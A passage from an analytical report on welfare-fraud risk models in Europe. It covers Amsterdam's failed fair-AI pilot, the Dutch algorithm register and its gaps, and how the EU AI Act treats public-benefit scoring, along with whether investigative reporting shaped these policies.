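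Court outcomes give a much lower count. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These numbers understate fraud because intent is hard to prove, but they do not support the two-day rule.

### Would people choose any better?

Some critics think the algorithm is the wrong target. Van Schie and colleagues trace the bias in Rotterdam back through decades of Dutch welfare policy. From the 1970s, governments tied benefits more closely to work and often portrayed those who fell short as exploiting the system. Their chapter cites the historian Chelsea Schields, who found that publicly funded research in the 1970s linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the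 city could have recognised the bias in advance by examining the model's categories in light of this history.

The argument is largely compatible with Lighthouse's, since a model trained on past investigations can reproduce old habits. But a history of ideas cannot show how often caseworkers singled out migrant mothers before 2017, so it cannot show whether the model made things better or worse.

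Algorithm Audit's committee thinks cities can use such models under strict conditions. It chose Rotterdam as its case partly because information requests by Argos and Lighthouse had made so much about the model public. El Aazani and colleagues would allow age, missed appointments and living arrangements as criteria but exclude gender, postcode, literacy, number of children and visits to a psychologist. They consider Rotterdam's method too complex to explain to residents and want cities to combine profiling with random checks. Their advice is not binding. Following it would not remove the largest effect Lighthouse found, because the committee accepts age as a criterion.

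Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, and let outsiders examine it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the attempt. Smart Check scored new welfare applications on 15 characteristics, leaving out gender, nationality and age, and was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. Unlike the Swedish agency, Amsterdam treated a needless investigation as a harm, and it wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of applicants from each group.

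The first version showed the same conflict between measures as the Swedish data. According to Lighthouse Reports, it flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Its precision was higher for non-Dutch applicants (67 percent versus 60 percent), but so was its false positive rate (44 percent versus 26 percent). By the formula above, 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. That difference is uncertain because the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

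The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining applications. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in precision and the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and others both grew.

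From June to August 2023 the model screened almost 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

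People involved drew different lessons from this. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had called in 2022 for an end to the experiment because it considered the model disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting bias for migrants as a whole could hide bias against migrant women. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who had also reviewed parts of Lighthouse's Swedish analysis, asked why AI should meet a higher standard than people.

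One short pilot cannot prove that a fair model is impossible. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging an application too low, which it could have corrected. Some of the group differences may also be due to chance, because the pilot covered so few applications. The reversal is harder to dismiss, because it means a model can pass a bias test before launch and fail in use. Berkers and Chen also expose a gap in the wider series, which lacks similar tests of caseworkers in Rotterdam and Sweden, so nobody can tell whether the models there were less fair than the caseworkers.

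Hilde Weerts, a researcher in Eindhoven, doubts that technical corrections can solve the problem. She argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* for tackling the underlying causes of discrimination, and suggests that preventing fraud might work better than detecting it. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using such algorithms altogether.

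Choosing people to check at random would avoid the biases of both models and caseworkers, but more people would face needless checks. On Rotterdam's figures, finding 315 breaches would take about 1,500 random checks, of which 1,185 would find nothing wrong. The model would need 1,000 checks, 685 of them needless, but its checks would fall more heavily on young people, parents and people with poor Dutch.

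## Did the series influence algorithm registers and the EU AI Act?

Both policies were under way before the series began. The Dutch parliament asked for an algorithm register in January 2021, and three months later the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would treat AI in public benefits as high-risk. Lighthouse had contributed to the Dutch debate before the series, with an article that prompted questions in parliament. The series could have influenced later changes to the AI Act, but there is little evidence that it did.

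| Date | Policy | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Dutch motion asks for a register | |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| December 2021 | | Argos article on Rotterdam |
| March 2022 | Dutch minister describes plans for a mandatory register | |
| December 2022 | Dutch national register goes online; EU member states agree their position on the Act | |
| March 2023 | | First instalments of the series |
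| June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position on the Act | |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the Act | French investigation |
| November 2024 | | Swedish investigation |

### How the Dutch register came about

The idea for the register came from the childcare benefits scandal. In their motion, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) asked the government to publish which algorithms it used, for what purpose and with which datasets, so that anyone could watch for discrimination. They also wanted the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models.

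The Argos article of December 2021 almost certainly came out of the programme's early work with Lighthouse Reports on the Rotterdam model. Four days after it appeared, Renske Leijten, an MP for the Socialist Party, sent the interior minister eleven questions that cited it. The minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, replied in March 2022 (*Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)*, by Leijten and Bruins Slot, 2022). She declined to judge whether the model was lawful, saying that was for the data protection authority and the courts to decide. When discussing the Court of Audit's criticism, not the Argos article, she noted that Rotterdam had put a first version of its own register online, with an entry on the welfare model.

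Leijten also asked the minister to find out which other municipalities and provinces used similar algorithms, but the minister left that research to local authorities and their supervisors. The minister said a mandatory national register was being prepared because parliament had asked for one, and that the government was still working out its legal form. The article thus prompted her to explain an existing plan in public.

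### Is registration compulsory?

The national Algorithm Register went online in December 2022, when organisations had no legal duty to use it. Digital Government, a government news site, reported the hundredth participating organisation in March 2024 and the thousandth algorithm in July 2025. The register listed 1,424 entries in April 2026.

Nobody knows how many government algorithms are missing from the Dutch register. In a parliamentary debate in January 2025, Volt MP Koekkoek compared the register's 600 entries at the time with an estimated 16,000 government algorithms (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2025). She complained that parliament had voted for compulsory registration more than three years earlier and that successive governments had put it off, partly to wait for the AI Act.

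Later that year, officials advised against a legal duty to register algorithms. In a note in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, they argued that a legal duty would slow registration and take a lot of time and money. Ministries instead agreed among themselves to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and the interior ministry encourages other authorities to take part. The mandatory register that Bruins Slot described has not been introduced.

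The gaps include an algorithm used by the benefits service at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (December 2026), an agency report based on de Volkskrant, said the service had still not registered the algorithm, which it had used since 2022. The service uses it to find parents who may have to repay large sums and offer them help. In 2025, the national Court of Audit had warned that information those parents shared could end up being used for fraud control.

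### How many welfare risk models does it list?

The best official count covers only national bodies. In mid-May 2025 the register contained 34 algorithms from five organisations under the social affairs ministry, according to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025). Five of these selected cases or scored them for risk:

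- two at the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits
- two at the SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit
- one at the labour inspectorate, which does not pay benefits

That leaves four at agencies that pay benefits. The count excludes municipalities, which pay the kind of welfare that Rotterdam's model dealt with. The letter therefore cannot show how many cities use something similar, which Leijten had asked in 2021.

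### What does an entry reveal?

An entry covers what an algorithm does, whether it is in use, how the authority classifies it and which impact assessments the authority has carried out. Many authorities leave the impact assessment field empty. In April 2026, it was empty in seven of the ten most recently changed entries, including the only one of the ten classified as a high-risk AI system, a recruitment tool.

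Government auditors found the same pattern in 37 entries from ten national organisations, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). Administrative details were nearly always in order, but the impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Authorities were supposed to weigh advantages and disadvantages but listed almost only advantages. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, which matters because cities often rely on suppliers, as Rotterdam did with Accenture.

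Even a complete register entry would not have been enough for Lighthouse's analysis, which depended on the trained model file and realistic records to run through it. Journalists can learn from a register that a model exists and what to request, which would have made some of Lighthouse's freedom-of-information requests easier. But a register contains only what the authority chooses to write about itself.

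### Why did the government refuse a separate inventory?

In March 2024, members of parliament asked for a list of all government algorithms that might be unlawful. The state's lawyer had raised doubts about automated selection after the EU court ruled in SCHUFA that a score can itself count as an automated decision.

The Dutch data protection authority took a milder view in October 2024. It advised that agencies need no specific law to select cases automatically if they use the result only to decide whether to make enquiries. It set five conditions:

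- The agency investigates possible discrimination beforehand and addresses it.
- It tests for discrimination periodically.
- Legal consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.
- Selection has no other significant effect on the person.
- The person can find out about the selection if a decision follows.

The government concluded that an inventory was no longer needed, because selection tools that meet these conditions do not fall under the ban on automated decisions. State secretaries Van Marum and Struycken confirmed the refusal to make one in July 2025, in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het bericht dat bestuursorganen risicoprofilering mogen toepassen*. But they also agreed that without clear documentation it is practically impossible to establish whether a decision rests solely on profiling.

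The MP Six Dijkstra had already pointed out the weakness in this reasoning during the January debate. He accepted that selection tools are not automatically illegal, but said this does not make them all legal. He asked for a list of the tools that failed the authority's conditions, which would have been narrower and more useful than the list originally requested, since the conditions decide whether a tool is allowed.

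The government now relies on the register to map these tools, but the register may be incomplete. The Dutch interior ministry's letter *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) discusses a study of public agencies. The researchers thought agencies might not recognise all their risk-selection tools as such, and an agency will not register a tool it does not recognise. The agencies said that an employee always examines a case before any decision, but their testing for bias was not yet routine. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalising from it.

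The agencies also said that their decisions did not mention risk selection. In 2022, Bruins Slot had told Leijten that during an investigation, authorities must inform people that an algorithm selected them and explain how the algorithm worked.

Human involvement is also in doubt at the tax authority, one of the agencies for which the government had sought the advice. In November 2026 the data protection authority found that the agency could not demonstrate meaningful human involvement and did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). This finding undermines the case for doing without an inventory.

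Lighthouse had no visible role in this dispute. Neither the 2025 answers nor the 2026 letter mentions the series. Both refer to the SCHUFA ruling and the authority's advice, and the letter also refers to an Amnesty report on ethnic profiling.

### What the AI Act says about public benefits

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

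The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained nearly the same sentence. The final version added the word "essential" and a reference to healthcare. Neither the series nor the Argos article can therefore be the origin of this entry. The proposal came out six days after the Rotterdam Court of Audit's report, far too soon for that report to have influenced it.

### Does choosing people for checks count?

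The entry does not mention fraud detection or selection for checks. An agency could argue that its model only selects files for an employee to open, and that the employee then evaluates eligibility.

The arguments for including such models are stronger. A check on a benefit recipient reviews whether that person is still entitled to the money, and it can lead to a reduction or a demand for repayment. The Act's preamble mentions systems that help determine whether recipients are legitimately entitled to benefits. The next entry in the annex, on credit scoring, makes an explicit exception for detecting financial fraud. The entry on public benefits has no such exception, though lawmakers could have added one if they had wanted to leave out welfare fraud models.

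Dutch agencies do not apply the entry uniformly. The SVB put one of its two risk-selection algorithms in the register's high-risk category and the other in the lower "impactful" category. The UWV put both of its selection algorithms in the lower category. Differences between the tools may justify the different categories, but the labels alone do not show what those differences are.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. Welfare agencies often describe their models this way. However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A program that scores each recipient on the likelihood of an error profiles them, so the exemption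 does not cover it.

This rule closes the exemption but adds nothing to the list, so if selecting people for checks falls outside point 5(a), profiling does not make it high-risk. The Act also covers only AI systems, which infer how to produce their results, not programs that only follow rules written by people. Rotterdam's model would meet this definition because it learned its decision trees from data, but a hand-written list of risk factors would not, even if it selected the same people. In July 2026 the Dutch standards institute published a method for testing profiling algorithms that the Act does not cover.

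In Sweden, a government inquiry proposed that the Post and Telecom Authority should supervise AI in public benefits and that IMY should supervise AI in law enforcement. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, warned in its comments, *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), that agencies which pay benefits and also look for fraud could fall under both supervisors, because the Act's definition of a law enforcement authority could cover them.

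The classification also affects what the public can see, because the Act puts law enforcement systems in a non-public part of the EU database. If Sweden treated benefit checks as law enforcement, outsiders could learn less about the agency's models than they could under the rules on public benefits.

### What will public bodies have to do?

A public authority that uses a high-risk system in this field will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe:

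- how, for how long and how often the authority will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect and what harm it could do to them
- how people will supervise it
- what the authority will do if something goes wrong

The authority must send the assessment results to the supervisor and register its use of the system in the EU database, along with a summary of the assessment. For welfare models, this would require Dutch authorities to provide some of the information they now often leave out. The Act also requires authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

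None of this requires an authority to publish its code, model file or training data, so it would not let journalists repeat Lighthouse's tests. Supervisors, however, can demand access to technical documentation.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that year, moved them to 2 December 2027. The Dutch data protection authority has urged organisations to start preparing for the rights assessment now, as Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt*.

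Under the transition rules adopted in 2024, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply with the Act, unless a significant design change makes the requirements apply sooner. CNAF began using its current model in January 2026. If that model counts as high-risk, CNAF could use it for more than four years before having to comply. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency cited the Act as its reason for withdrawing a model in 2025, long before either deadline.

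One part of the Act, a ban on certain forms of social scoring, has applied since February 2025. The banned forms include scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of an agency that estimates the likelihood of welfare fraud from characteristics with no apparent relevance, such as the nationality of a recipient's spouse. Under the guidelines, agencies may use relevant, lawfully collected data to detect fraud. The ban could therefore apply to a model with arbitrary inputs, but it does not outlaw all risk scoring.

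### Did anyone cite the series in the EU debate?

Some of these duties were added to the Act after the Commission's proposal, so the series could in principle have influenced them. The proposal placed most obligations on the companies that develop AI. In November 2021, European Digital Rights, AlgorithmWatch and more than a hundred other organisations demanded that users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the systems they use. The member states accepted a registration duty for public bodies in December 2022, also before the series was published.

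The European Parliament added the rights assessment to its position in June 2023, three months after the first instalments, and negotiators worked out the rule on profiling in the talks that followed. On timing alone, the series could have influenced both. But campaigners had asked for the assessment sixteen months before the series, and no known speech, amendment or campaign paper credits Lighthouse with either change.

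AlgorithmWatch had already called for public registers of automated decision-making systems in the public sector in its 2020 report *Automating Society*. It later helped AUTO-WELF, a research project covering eight countries, develop recommendations on welfare, published as *Curtail public dependencies of private tech*. They call for public consultation before authorities introduce new systems, and for researchers, unions and civil society groups to help design oversight. They also warn that audit offices and equality bodies often lack the resources or expertise to judge such systems, and that welfare states depend too heavily on private technology companies.

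The first document predates the series and the second does not mention Lighthouse, so neither is a response to the reporting. AlgorithmWatch's closest documented link to the series is the French court case. It joined the case as an intervener, and the claimants cite Lighthouse and Le Monde.

The clearest citation in the European policy debate came after the Act became law. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Social Welfare* (2025), a briefing for charitable funders, uses the Rotterdam and French investigations to argue for more funding for this kind of work. It also says Algorithm Audit wrote its advice on welfare profiling in response to Lighthouse's reporting, and that the Dutch digital ministry accepted the advice as a standard municipalities can use.

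The first claim fits Algorithm Audit's reasons for choosing Rotterdam. But the briefing is weak evidence of cause and effect, because the fund presents its own grantees' work as proof of what such funding can achieve. The briefing also dates the French investigation to 2021 instead of 2023, and puts the number of French households flagged at 13 million, when the model selects only a small share of households for checks. It credits an Amnesty report from October 2021 with helping to bring down a Dutch government that had resigned that January.
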